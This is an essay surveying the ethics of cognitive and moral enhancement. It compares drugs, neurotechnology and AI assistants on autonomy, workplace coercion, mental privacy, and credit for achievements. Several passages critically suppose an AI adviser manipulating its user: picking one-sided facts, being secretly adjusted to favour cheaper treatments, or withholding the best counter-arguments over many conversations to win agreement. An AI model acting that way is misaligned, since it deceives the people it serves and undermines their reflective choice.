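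In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose the Socratic adviser that Erler and Müller prefer, which would challenge the user's position, help her analyse the arguments and leave the decision to her. Lara (2021) later argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI could improve people morally more effectively than human teaching only if it increased their ability to decide reflectively, rather than aiming to influence their behaviour directly.

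Richter mentions a proposal to save public money by cutting expensive treatments for elderly people, which is a good test of both designs. Suppose Amina sits on a regional health board that spends £2 million a year on a treatment for 40 patients over 80. The treatment extends their lives by an average of one year each, or 40 years in total. The same money could pay for a heart clinic that would give younger patients 200 extra years in total. Amina has told her adviser that health spending should do as much good as possible, and that people deserve equal respect whatever their age.

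The artificial moral adviser can check the figures and point out that moving the money would add 160 years of life. But Amina hasn't said how to combine her two values, so the adviser could reach opposite recommendations from them. If equal respect limits what the board may do to maximise years of life, the adviser should recommend keeping the treatment. If equal respect is one consideration to weigh against others, 160 years may be enough to outweigh it. Picking one interpretation without telling her would make the decision depend on an assumption from the adviser's developers or training data. Asking her which she means would make the adviser work more like the Socratic assistant.

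The Socratic assistant might ask Amina whether the board should also refuse the treatment to a 45-year-old who would gain only one year from it. If she says yes, her view depends on the size of the benefit, not on age. It might then ask which rule she would choose if she didn't know how old she was, a question adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Richter thinks this question counts against the cut, because nobody would want to be refused treatment. That doesn't follow, since someone who didn't know her age might prefer the rule that gave her a better chance of reaching 80.

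Suppose Amina concludes that the board should require the same minimum benefit for the price at every age. Her rule would still refuse treatment to most of the 40 patients, but she could explain to a patient's daughter why she supports it. Richter uses the philosopher Alison Hills's distinction between moral knowledge and moral understanding. Amina might know that a policy is right because a reliable adviser told her so, but to understand why it is right, she must grasp the reasons. The Socratic assistant is better at producing understanding, which matters especially for someone who must answer to the public.

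Questions can steer people too. An assistant that first asked Amina to picture an 82-year-old who hopes to attend her granddaughter's wedding might have led her to keep the treatment. Richter reports that Lara and Rodríguez-López require any nudges from such an assistant to be neutral, transparent and easy to resist. The last two requirements seem achievable, but it is hard to say what a neutral order of questions would be. Questioning also takes time, which Amina may not have on the evening before a vote.

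The artificial moral adviser is more useful to someone whose values are settled but who lacks information, such as a vegetarian who wants to know which medicines contain gelatine. For decisions like Amina's, the Socratic assistant better protects her autonomy.

### The critique of computational morality

Richter doubts that current approaches to building AI advisers can improve people morally. A rule-based system needs someone to decide in advance which principle takes priority, and a system that learns from examples reproduces patterns of behaviour without examining whether they are justified. In one experiment he describes, researchers used human data to train a simulated robot to attend to crying babies on its way to fetch milk. The robot behaved well only because the people it learned from did. Richter thinks people justify and criticise moral claims through social practices, which neither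 rules nor statistical patterns can replace.

His most relevant objection to the artificial moral adviser is that people need to be challenged to develop critical judgement. Good friends and teachers sometimes disapprove of our ideas, while a system that mostly affirms its user's preferences may hinder that development. The objection is strong against flattering chatbots but only partly fair to Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal. An adviser that consistently applied Amina's commitment to equal respect might tell her that the cut she favours is wrong. The objection is stronger if her stated values are mistaken, because the adviser would apply them anyway.

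Richter concludes that artificial moral experts can't enhance us morally unless their developers begin from a deeper analysis of moral competence. That seems too demanding, because a friend with no theory of moral competence can still ask a question that changes someone's mind, and an assistant might too. His point about social practices is more useful. Amina's board has other members, public minutes and perhaps an appeals process, which can all expose a bad argument she accepted from an assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice in private has none of these checks.

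### How drugs differ from advisers

A drug can also affect moral decisions. If Amina took one that increased her empathy, she might find the cut unbearable, but the drug wouldn't give her a reason to keep the treatment that she could examine. She also might not know how much of her reaction came from the drug. An AI adviser that told her the cut was cruel would at least give her a claim she could dispute. This is part of the case for preferring AI to biotechnology for moral enhancement, as Lara and Deckers do.

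Lara argues that disregard for personal autonomy undermines the main AI proposals for moral enhancement as well as the biomedical ones. An AI adviser can give reasons for its verdicts, which a drug can't, but someone who accepts every verdict without assessing the reasons gains little from them. Reasons can also mislead in ways that a drug can't, because an adviser can choose true but one-sided facts to suit a particular listener.

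A drug also can't detect what Amina is deciding and adapt its effect to the answer somebody wants, though its manufacturer wants to sell more of it and anyone who secretly drugged her would have an aim of his own. An AI adviser can respond to each of her doubts, which makes it useful when it serves her but dangerous when it serves someone else.

Changes to a person's motives can be harder to detect than bad arguments because, as Fekete warns, a brain intervention can alter the judgement they would use to evaluate it. Months of conversation with an assistant could also change someone's values, but there would be a record of what the assistant said. Amina would want to vote again if she learned that someone had put an empathy drug in the board's coffee, or that the company had adjusted her assistant to favour cheaper treatments. In the second case, she could also reread the conversation and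 see which of the assistant's arguments still convinced her.

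## The freedom to refuse, bodily integrity and mental privacy

If someone secretly put an empathy drug in the health board's coffee, Amina could not refuse it. People under pressure to use a technology can usually still refuse, though they may get a lower grade or lose a promotion or a job. Whether the pressure is wrong depends on who applies it, what people lose by refusing, and what the technology does to those who give in.

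### Orders, threats and competitive pressure

*Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism* (Erler, 2020) separates compulsion from two kinds of coercion. Compulsion leaves no choice, as when someone drugs a person's coffee. In direct coercion, someone in authority tells people, openly or through hints, that they are expected to use the technology. Indirect coercion involves no such requirement. For example, an employer might hire the most productive applicants, which pressures all of them to take whatever makes people productive.

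Direct coercion includes orders to use the technology and threats to penalize those who refuse. Most orders at work carry an unspoken threat, but a manager could tell her staff to try an AI assistant and not penalize those who don't.

Some of the examples in the table are real. Erler reports that US military pilots who refuse amphetamines can lose the chance to fly combat missions, and that students feel pressure to take stimulants for their grades. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. The other entries are hypothetical.

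| | Order | Threat | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stimulant** | A commander tells a pilot to take one | The pilot may lose combat missions | Students fear that classmates who take them will get better grades |
| **Implant** | A firm tells its traders to have one fitted | Traders who refuse lose their bonus | Firms hire the fastest traders, most of whom have one |
| **Attention-monitoring headband** | A school tells pupils to wear one | Pupils who refuse get a lower mark for effort | Parents buy one because other children seem to be improving |
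| **AI assistant** | A manager tells her staff to draft reports with one | Coinbase dismisses engineers who don't adopt AI tools | A developer's colleagues finish twice as much work with AI |

Competitive pressure is not always the mildest of the three. Someone who defies one employer's threat can look for another job, but if a whole profession comes to expect what only enhanced people can do, an unenhanced worker may find no job in it. Erler calls coercion "unconditional" when nobody could reasonably expect the person to accept any of the alternatives.

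### Why bodily integrity protects people from pills and surgery

Bodily integrity is the right to resist unwanted interference with one's body. It is a strong ground for refusing a stimulant or an implant, because the person doesn't have to show that either would harm her. A surgeon wrongs a patient by operating against her will, even if the operation goes well.

This ground is compatible with the weak version of Levy's parity principle, because it doesn't treat the brain as special. It would equally protect someone whose employer ordered her to take a pill for her digestion.

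The right to refuse has exceptions. Many American hospitals require staff to have flu vaccinations because an infected nurse could endanger frail patients, and some have fired workers who refused on non-medical grounds. Erler thinks employers might also be justified in requiring a drug that prevented deaths in medicine or air travel, but not one that only raised profits. The most likely candidate at present is modafinil for sleep-deprived doctors, since one trial he cites found that it helped their memory and decision-making, although a hospital could let them sleep instead.

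Erler argues that bodily integrity counts against most orders and threats meant to make people use an enhancement, but not against competitive pressure to use one, because in that case nobody imposes anything on anyone's body. He still gives three reasons why such pressure can be objectionable. The enhancement may be unsafe. It may help people put up with conditions they should not have to accept, as when a company cancels bereavement leave because its staff can take a pill for grief. Or it may have bad effects unrelated to health, such as a focus so intense that the user can't relax with her family in the evening.

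Bodily integrity is a much weaker reason to refuse the headband. A headband that only records brain activity touches the scalp but puts nothing into the body. An AI assistant doesn't touch its user at all, so anyone who refuses to use one needs a different reason.

### Job training and brain-monitoring headbands

Erler and Müller discuss an employer who requires staff to wear headbands that monitor their focus and are meant to improve it. They suggest this may be no different from compulsory job training, which most people accept. Training also aims to change how employees think, and those who refuse it may lose their jobs. The comparison looks even stronger for an AI assistant, since employees don't have to wear anything.

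They also consider two replies on the employee's behalf. One appeals to cognitive liberty, which they define, following Bublitz, as freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes. That definition covers only refusal, but Fekete also cites Bublitz for the freedom to seek mental alteration. The other appeals to mental privacy. In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a human right to mental privacy, which would protect the information about people that devices record from their brains. Genetic Literacy Project's *Do we have a human right to the privacy of our brain* (2017) quotes them as saying that the mind has traditionally been seen as "a kind of last refuge of personal freedom and self-determination".

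Privacy does distinguish the headband from ordinary training. An employee can think about her holiday during a dull course, and nobody will know unless it shows on her face. A working headband would reveal that her attention had drifted.

The BrainCo headbands in Chinese schools raise the same issue. Erler and Müller doubt that reporting attention levels to a teacher violates pupils' mental privacy, because teachers already watch for distracted-looking pupils and call them out. That is a fair point about a single reading, but a headband can keep a continuous record, while a teacher only glances at each child now and then. A child who has learned to look attentive also can't hide inattention from the headband.

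Erler and Müller think a stronger objection is that people may feel they are under oppressive surveillance. They also ask whether cognitive liberty includes a right to let one's mind wander occasionally, which may help creative thinking. Researchers have questioned how reliably such headbands measure brain activity, and even an accurate reading may not show whether a pupil is concentrating on the lesson or on her phone. A school might then punish a child for having ADHD or for finding the lesson too easy.

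The data could help a school compare teaching styles or notice that a gifted pupil is bored. Comparing teaching styles needs only class averages, so teachers would not have to see each child's score. Wearing the headband should still be optional, which is hard to achieve when a child's own teacher is asking.

Cognitive liberty is a weaker ground for refusing an AI assistant. Erler points out that working at a computer for many hours also changes how a person thinks, and hardly anyone calls that a violation of their liberty. If the right covers every unwanted influence on thinking, it also rules out compulsory training, but if it covers only direct interference with the brain, it doesn't apply to an assistant.

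The comparison with training has a different weakness. Training normally ends, and the employee can take what she learned to her next job. But she may have to use an AI assistant for as long as she stays, and it may leave her less skilled than she would otherwise have been, as happened to the programmers who let AI write their code. That resembles Erler's third reason, a bad effect other than on health, so his account gives her some ground for refusing. Her objection is also stronger if she has to answer for the work. A doctor whose hospital orders her to sign AI-written diagnoses without giving her time to check them can reasonably refuse, even if she is happy to use AI for her letters.

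An employee who simply disapproves of AI has a weaker case. Erler compares people who reject enhancement on principle with "Neo-Luddites", who reject most modern technology. He imagines one who wants an academic career but will not use email. It would be kind of the university to accept his application on paper, but Erler thinks it does him no wrong if it declines, because the benefits of computers outweigh the pressure to use them. Whether that reasoning extends to AI depends on how large AI's benefits are and who gets them.

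### The firm that wanted to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are accepted) per engineer per month. He et al. studied 802 developers at the company. They call the goal a mandate, but use that word for anything from a stated expectation to enforced adoption. An output target is closer to competitive pressure than to an order for everyone to use a particular tool.

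The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and further as she used it more.

Of the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 113 never used the company's two main AI coding tools. Some of them may have left before the tools arrived rather than refused to use them, since the data begin in January 2024. By spring 2026, only a few dozen developers were still working without AI, and the company measured them against the same target as everyone else.

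Refusing the tools also didn't keep AI out of a developer's work. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored, so a developer who wrote all her own code would still have spent much of her reviewing time on AI-written code. The number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. Automated reviewers checked most new code, whether or not its author had used AI.

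Erler's argument for tolerating such pressure requires benefits that outweigh it, and their size is uncertain in this case. He and colleagues counted changes to the code but didn't measure their value. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but people chose how much to use the tools. The results therefore don't show that a reluctant developer would produce more if her manager forced her to use AI. The share of activity outside normal hours also rose from 7 to 11 per cent, a modest drawback that wasn't included in the target.

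The company's logs recorded how many lines of code AI wrote for each developer and, for one tool, how much it cost. An employer with such logs can easily identify who is avoiding AI. It would be fairer to judge developers by the quality and amount of their work and let them choose their tools, unless the employer can show that the work requires AI.

### UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology

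In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base policies on. The Recommendation covers devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system, such as headbands and implants, but not ordinary AI assistants.

According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, UNESCO's Recommendation asks states to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement. It also asks them to ban enhancements that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and to publish guidance on which uses are acceptable, prohibited or subject to strict conditions.

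A UNESCO brochure adds more specific rules: workers must opt in to neurotechnology and be able to opt out at any time, and healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. The Chinese trials took place years before the Recommendation, but a school that gave every pupil a headband to improve their attention would now go against it.

The ban on indirect pressure goes further than Erler would, and it is hard to see how a government could enforce it. Suppose some job applicants use a headband that improves their focus, and employers hire whoever does the best work. No single person has pressured the other applicants. To end the pressure, the government would have to stop people from using the headband, which protects one group's freedom by restricting another's, or stop employers from rewarding good work. A more workable rule would forbid employers from asking whether applicants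 use neurotechnology and from favouring those who do.

If a country enacted the Recommendation and nothing else, employers would have to let staff refuse a headband but might still be able to dismiss them for refusing an AI assistant. Bodily integrity justifies treating implants differently from AI assistants, but it is a much weaker reason for treating headbands differently, especially if the assistant records more about the employee than the headband does.

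### Whether conversations deserve the same protection as brain data

The Recommendation also covers data from outside the brain that someone could use to infer a person's mental states. The brochure's examples are eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance. If these data deserve protection because of what they reveal, conversations with an AI assistant deserve it at least as much. A headband might show that the historian is distracted, while her conversations might show that she has lost faith in her book, fears for her job and has begun applying for others.

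In *Large Language Models as a Semantic Interface and Ethical Mediator*, Shenderuk-Zhidkov and Hramov (2026) argue that when a language model interprets brain recordings, regulators need to consider the interpretation as well as the raw data. In one of their examples, a brain pattern associated with frustration could mean that someone needs help, wants to change tasks or is in physical discomfort, and the model has to guess which from context. A company that stores conversations rarely has to guess, because people write that they are frustrated and explain why.

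The main argument for treating brain data differently is that people choose what to type but can't choose what their brains reveal. This is a good reason for extra protection when a device collects the data. But choosing what to type protects people less than it seems to. Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90 per cent of internet users agreed to terms of service they had not read, and they note that Apple's contractors listened to recordings of people talking to Siri. A company could also combine months of messages to infer something the user never meant to disclose, such as depression.

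Rollnert Liern (2026) explains that freedom of thought in international law protects people from having to disclose their thoughts, being punished for them and having them altered. Rollnert Liern proposes a presumption that each intervention is illegitimate unless someone justifies it. A similar presumption would suit stored conversations with an assistant, because many people use an assistant to work out what they think before they are ready to tell anyone. An employer or a police force would then need a specific and serious reason to read these conversations.

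UNESCO's rules for the workplace could apply here with little change. They would forbid employers from using data about workers' mental states for purposes the workers had not agreed to, or collecting it outside working hours. A law firm might still need to check that staff were not pasting clients' confidential information into a chatbot, but it would not need to read an employee's late-night questions about whether she is in the right career.

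### Damaging a device as a personal assault

Deleting someone's conversations or notes is a different wrong from reading them. Carter and Palermos's argument that it could amount to a personal assault runs roughly as follows:

1. A device can be part of a person's mind, as the extended mind thesis holds.
2. Deliberately damaging a part of a person that supports her mental abilities is an assault on her.
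3. So deliberately damaging such a device can be an assault on her, and not merely on her property.

The case of Otto's notebook makes the conclusion attractive but doesn't show that the notebook was part of him. If a neighbour burned it out of spite, Otto would lose more than some cheap stationery, but the act would be just as cruel if the notebook were only a tool he needed.

Smaller interferences are a better test. A punch is an assault even if it leaves no bruise, because people have a right not to be hit. Suppose a colleague switches off the historian's phone for a minute to annoy her. If her assistant is part of her mind, he has deliberately disabled part of it. Yet this seems rude rather than violent, and it becomes serious only if she loses something important. The argument also makes the wrong depend heavily on intention. Someone who steals her phone to sell it doesn't mean to damage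 her memory, though she may lose as much as if he did.

An implant is a clearer case, because anyone who damages it interferes with the wearer's body, whether or not the extended mind thesis is true. Erler adds that a hacker who used an implant to alter the wearer's memories or thoughts would seriously violate her cognitive liberty. He thinks even competitive pressure to have an implant would be objectionable if the implant carried a real risk of such attacks.

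The law could punish someone more severely for deliberately destroying a notebook or AI assistant when the victim depends on it to think or remember. A court would then have to find out what Otto could no longer do without his notebook, which is much easier than deciding whether it was part of his mind.

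## Achievement, authenticity and identity

Examiners, employers and readers want to know how much of a good piece of work belongs to the person who handed it in. This question is harder to avoid than the similar one about Otto's notebook, since a court can punish whoever burns the notebook without deciding whether it was part of him. Critics of enhancement have long argued that drugs make people's successes less their own, and an AI system that can write the whole essay seems to make the problem worse.

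### Whose success it is

In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, published in The New Atlantis in 2003, Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, argues that ordinary self-improvement works through means that people can understand as they use them. Someone who keeps facing what frightens her can see how this makes her braver. But a drug acts on her body while she "plays no role at all", and she feels its effects without being able to connect them with anything she did. Kass concludes that success that results from such an outside intervention is "detachable from the agent".

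Kass makes an exception for a drug that steadies a surgeon's hands, which he doesn't consider cheating because it isn't the source of her skill. He also grants that someone made more alert by coffee or Ritalin can tell that she is doing the learning herself. But he says that using a calculator doesn't mean he knows arithmetic. His objection therefore applies much less to a student who takes Adderall than to one who hands in a chatbot's essay.

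AI does better by Kass's other standard, that people should be able to understand how the means work on them. When an assistant objects to a student's argument, it does so in words, and she can see why answering the objection improves the essay. Kass says that people can in principle see external technologies working on them and walk away. But understanding how the essay got better doesn't make the improvement hers, because she might follow every step of an argument that she had no part in making.

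The philosopher Michael Sandel raises a similar objection in *The Case Against Perfection* (2004). As enhancement plays a larger part in an athlete's success, he observes, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". He sees some merit in this objection but doesn't think lost effort is the main problem. He points out that people admire the baseball player Pete Rose, who succeeded through grit, but also Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look easy, and that nobody thinks a mediocre basketball player deserves more acclaim than Michael Jordan for training harder. Sandel's deeper worry is about the wish to master nature, and that worry is harder to apply to AI.

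The philosopher Frances Kamm replied to the charge of passivity in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a person who freely chooses an enhancement after thinking it over is using the same reflection that guides ordinary self-improvement, so it is unclear why the result should count as passive or inauthentic. Kass had anticipated a similar argument, saying that choosing to drink doesn't make the drinker the agent of the change that alcohol causes in him.

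Kamm's reply works for the stimulant because the student still has to write the essay after choosing to take the pill. It wouldn't work for someone who hires a ghostwriter, however carefully she thought about whom to hire. Someone who freely chooses an aid is responsible for using it, but whether she earns credit for the result depends on what she does afterwards.

### The mathematician on modafinil

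Gordon and Willis (2022), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement and the value of achievements*, follow the argument through several rounds, starting with an analogy from Carter and Pritchard's *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*. A player who uses a cheat code to remove the obstacles from a computer game can still win, but the win is worth much less. The worry is that cognitive enhancement devalues intellectual work in the same way.

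Carter and Pritchard distinguish weak achievements from strong ones. A weak achievement is any success that comes from ability rather than luck, such as lifting a cup off a table. A strong achievement also overcomes a significant obstacle or uses significant skill. Their example is Moddy, a student who takes modafinil while working on a maths puzzle that she would otherwise have abandoned. In Gordon and Willis's more demanding version, the puzzle is Fermat's Last Theorem, Moddy has worked on it for over a decade, and she takes the drug only when her concentration fails near the end. She wouldn't have found the proof without modafinil, but it is still due mainly to her mathematical skill, so a strong achievement can depend on a drug.

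The philosopher Wang finds this insufficient. Wang agrees with Gwen Bradford that achievements are valuable largely because they are difficult. Enhancements often reduce that difficulty, even if they didn't for Moddy. Wang instead defends enhancement by arguing that people can show intellectual virtue in how they use an enhancement, and that after long and responsible use it can become integrated into their own way of thinking.

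Gordon and Willis are dissatisfied with both answers. Moddy shows that enhancement *can* leave an achievement intact, but a critic can accept this and still say that it usually doesn't. Wang's answer sets a high bar, because integration requires the user either to understand why the enhancement is reliable or to have continuing two-way interaction with it. Gordon and Willis expect some technologies to meet this second condition more often than drugs do. If so, Wang's defence fits an AI assistant better than the pills it was meant for, since a student can answer an assistant and get a different reply. *Not Extended, but Enhanced* takes the opposite approach and argues that the criteria for integration can also apply to improvements inside the head. Either way, integration takes long use, which is also how people become dependent on an addictive drug or on a chatbot that does all the work.

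Their alternative is to look at what people attempt next. An achievement can lose value because it lacks ambition, as well as because it relied on a drug. Its ambition depends on the skill and effort it requires, the obstacles in the way, and how far it goes beyond what the person has done before. By the last measure, a novice who climbs a medium-sized mountain may be more ambitious than an expert who climbs Everest. Psychological research suggests that success gives people the confidence to set harder goals, and new knowledge can make them curious about what they still don't know. So even if Moddy's proof is worth less because of the modafinil, taking the drug may lead to a more ambitious series of achievements than giving up would have.

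This is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence on AI is less encouraging. The chess students with help on demand relied on it more and more. Moddy's confidence is well founded because she did the mathematics, whereas the Turkish students who practised with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. A student with such unfounded confidence may well choose a harder project, but she won't have achieved more if the AI does the hard part.

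In *An aristotelian approach to cognitive enhancement*, Radoilska (2010) argues for the stricter view that enhancement can't be good for people as knowers, because getting things right presupposes an achievement they deserve credit for. Moddy is a difficult case for this view, since it would be strange to withhold all credit for ten years of mathematics because of a pill taken in the last week.

### Two essays with the same mark

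Suppose the student on Adderall and the student with the AI assistant write equally good essays and both get 75. The drug helped the first student overcome tiredness, which makes an essay harder to finish but isn't what the essay is supposed to test. Her essay is an achievement in Carter and Pritchard's sense, and a strong one if it took real skill.

The second student's credit depends on what she did during the conversation. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, distinguish complementary from substitutive uses of a chatbot. It complements a student's work when it suggests ideas and she writes the text, but substitutes for her when it produces the text, which they say she then didn't write. This student used the assistant in both ways, so she deserves credit for her argument but not much for the style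 of the paragraphs it redrafted. A single mark of 75 doesn't show that difference.

Many students let the chatbot do much more than this. In a survey of American college students that Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias cite, over half said they simply asked a chatbot to solve a problem, and 38 per cent copied and pasted the problem into it. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias also describe a "ghostwriter effect", in which people think they wrote something the tool produced. This is a problem for Kass's view that a person on Ritalin can tell from her own experience that she is the one learning. If AI users can be wrong about who wrote a text, their sense of authorship is weak evidence of what they contributed.

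Nyholm's test for genuine enhancement is whether the person deserves praise, which usually requires special effort, talent, sacrifice or some other form of excellence. The first student passes if her essay shows any of these. Someone who types in the essay title and submits the output fails, as does the man who places AlphaGo's stones. The second student passes for only some parts of her essay.

The test can seem too strict about people who direct an AI system well. A historian who spends a week steering an agent through an archive, rejecting bad leads and noticing what it missed, may deserve praise for her direction, as a film director does. But directing the agent is a different achievement from writing the history herself, and her readers should know which one she did.

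Nyholm and several coauthors have argued that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame, because a user may earn little credit for good output yet take full blame for bad output. Suppose the assistant gives the second student a brilliant comparison between two novels and a fabricated quotation, and she puts both in her essay without checking. She earns little credit for the comparison because she did nothing clever to get it, but she is to blame for the quotation because she could easily have looked it up.

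People treat credit and blame differently in many other settings, which makes this asymmetry look less unfair. They blame drivers for running a red light but don't praise them for stopping at one. Praise usually requires doing better than anyone could expect, while carelessness is enough for blame. The asymmetry weakens if the user takes more care. A student who checks twenty quotations and removes three false ones deserves some credit for the essay's accuracy. If no reasonable student could have found an error, much of the blame should go to whoever supplied the assistant or required her to use it.

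This asymmetry between credit and blame does not arise for a student who takes Adderall. She wrote the whole essay herself, so she gets both credit for what is good in it and blame for what is bad.

Credit also matters less in some activities than in others. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025) consider psychedelics, virtual reality and AI, and conclude that the most promising forms of moral enhancement largely avoid the objection about cheapened achievement. One reason to agree is that much of the value of acting well comes from its effects on other people. If an assistant's question prompts a man to visit his lonely brother, the visit is as welcome as if he had thought of it himself. Credit matters more for an exam essay, since its main purpose is to show what the student can do.

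### More capacity, more responsibility

The student who could have checked the quotation is to blame partly because checking was so easy. This suggests, more generally, that people become responsible for more as they become able to do more. Sandel fears that this will lead to an "explosion" of responsibility, a burden he thinks people are lucky to be without. A coach can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, but if players could choose their height, he might blame one for being too short. On some baseball teams, players already criticised teammates for "playing naked", meaning without stimulants.

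The technical term for having so much control over oneself is hyperagency. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, rebuilds Sandel's worry as an argument about well-being. In simplified form, its steps are:

1. Enhancing people's capacities is likely to give them more responsibilities.
2. People generally want to meet their responsibilities, so they will have more desires to satisfy.
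3. They will probably fail to satisfy these extra desires.
4. Unsatisfied desires make their lives go worse.
5. So, other things equal, people should not enhance their capacities.

Two cases from the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell support the first step. A man collapses on a railway platform, and the only bystander has no duty to resuscitate him because she doesn't know how. That day she takes a course at work that teaches her. On her way home another man collapses, and now she does have a duty. Gordon adds that she seems to have the same duty if, instead of taking the course, she has bought an app that gives her the timing of the chest compressions. Extra capacity can therefore bring extra responsibility even when the capacity comes from a device.

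In preliminary research by Hannah Maslen and colleagues, laypeople saw no obvious link between taking cognitive enhancers and being more responsible, although they generally agreed that children and people with dementia are less responsible because they have less capacity. Perhaps people think of the extra capacity as belonging to the drug.

Gordon accepts most of the argument but rejects the third step. A bomb disposal expert who walks past a bomb has a duty that other passers-by lack, but she has it because she can defuse the bomb. An enhancement that creates a responsibility also tends to give people the means to meet it. The argument would also imply that people have a reason to weaken the abilities they already have, because greater capacity would make them worse off by giving them more to do. Almost nobody believes that.

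This reply is persuasive about a pill that makes someone better at everything her job requires. AI, however, can raise some capacities much more than others. The software engineers in He and colleagues' study doubled their output of code changes, but nothing suggests that they became twice as good at reviewing them. Someone who signs off on more work than she can check has taken on responsibilities that her new capacity doesn't help her meet. Sandel's "explosion" is then a real danger, but it comes from an imbalance between producing work and checking it, which an employer could correct by giving people more time to check.

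A capacity that comes from a subscription can disappear while other people still expect it. If patients come to expect a doctor to spot every rare disease because her software usually does, it would be unfair to hold her to that standard when the software is down. Her responsibility should depend on what she can do at the time.

### Being the same person and being true to oneself

Using a drug or an AI assistant almost never makes someone a different person in the literal sense, though people sometimes describe a change in their abilities or character that way. Metaphysicians ask what makes an adult the same person as the child in an old photograph, and neither taking Adderall to stay up nor talking to a chatbot gives any reason to doubt that someone is still the same person.

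The identity at stake is usually what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself", such as being a mother, a Catholic or a good mathematician. AI can threaten a person's practical identity even if that person never uses AI. After losing to AlphaGo, the Go player Lee Sedol said that he would retire from competition and that playing Go had become meaningless for him. He could still play as well as before, but being one of the best Go players no longer meant the same thing to him.

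To be authentic is to be true to oneself, but philosophers disagree about what this involves. As Gordon explains in an earlier paper, essentialists think each person has a stable core, which she can discover and live by. Existentialists think people decide who to become, and are authentic when their choices fit values they would endorse on reflection. If a shy woman takes a drug that makes her outgoing, an essentialist might say she is hiding her true self, while an existentialist might say she is creating it.

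Creating oneself sounds paradoxical, since somebody must already exist to do the creating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy resolves this by treating the self being created as a practical identity. A shy woman, for example, already exists and can decide what kind of person she wants to be. Most people both discover and create who they are. A student may find out that she loves arguing, which she didn't choose, and then decide to become a lawyer.

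Gordon thinks the dispute about the true self has reached an impasse, partly because critics of enhancement tend towards the essentialist view and its supporters towards the existentialist one. She proposes asking instead whether a particular belief is authentic. Her conditions for authenticity adapt David Wasserman and S. Matthew Liao's account of authentic emotion. A person should be able to give up the belief when they meet good reasons against it. The belief should strengthen or weaken with the evidence, and it shouldn't take up far more of their attention than its importance warrants. It also shouldn't make them feel alienated from their former self, unless the change results from their own deliberate choice.

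These conditions don't require a belief to be spontaneous, since that would make any belief reached by careful thought inauthentic. They also don't rule out enhancement. If a memory drug helps someone remember a claim that she would stop believing on learning it was false, her belief meets the conditions. A brainwashed person's beliefs don't meet them, because no evidence could change those beliefs.

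### A mood drug, a model of oneself and a persuasive assistant

Wasserman and Liao's original conditions are useful for judging a drug that changes someone's mood. Suppose a man takes one that makes him cheerful. If he is still saddened by his sister's illness, and more upset by it than by a lost umbrella, his feelings are responding to his life, and the drug may only have removed a gloom unrelated to his circumstances. If he is equally cheerful at her bedside and at a party, his feelings no longer respond to his life as they should. Kass imagines a drug called "erotogenin" that perfectly mimics falling in love, and says it would matter to him if a woman loved him only because she was taking it. Wasserman and Liao's account explains why, since her love would stay the same whatever he was like.

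A developer can take a general language model and train it further on someone's emails and articles, so that its text resembles what she would have written. The training doesn't change her brain. The text may sound more like her than a standard assistant's prose, so an essentialist might call it authentic. She may also have a better claim to credit than someone who uses a standard model, because her past work shaped the output.

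But the model can sound like her without expressing what she thinks, because it learned from what she had already written and she may have changed her mind since. An existentialist would object that it offers her old opinions just when she is deciding what to say next. Even a perfectly accurate model would only be predicting her decision. Fekete makes this point about people's preferences, saying that predicting them doesn't give the predictor ownership of the person's life. A letter from the model becomes her own when she reads it and agrees with it, but if she lets the model answer her friends without checking the replies, they are hearing from a good imitation of her.

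A writer who edits the model's drafts may also learn that her own style has tics she dislikes, which is a kind of self-discovery, and decide to write differently. The model will keep reproducing those tics unless the developer trains it on her revised drafts.

An assistant that gradually shapes someone's opinions is the hardest of the three to judge. Suppose a woman discusses the news with one every evening for two years, and by the end she supports a policy she used to oppose. This may be no worse than two years of reading a good newspaper. Gordon's conditions suggest asking whether she would reconsider if she saw strong evidence against the policy, and whether she is only as confident as her evidence justifies. If the assistant had withheld the best counter-arguments to win her agreement, she might pass the first test and still have a badly distorted view, because she never saw the arguments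 that would have changed her mind.

The condition about alienation is less helpful here. A sudden change of opinion feels strange, but one spread over 700 conversations may never feel like a change, so it can pass the test even if it is just as unwelcome. Choosing to use the assistant didn't mean she chose to change her politics. She would learn more by comparing her present views with an old diary, or with the first month of conversations, than by asking herself whether she feels like the same person.

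### Becoming more alike

Even if each user of an AI assistant remains true to herself, many users may become more like one another. Kass raised this worry about biotechnology in 2003. He thought people would use it to satisfy the most common desires, which might raise "the floor" of human possibility but greatly lower "the ceiling". Two students who take a stimulant still decide what to write, and their essays can be as different with the drug as without it. An AI assistant supplies the content, so it could make people's work alike much more directly.

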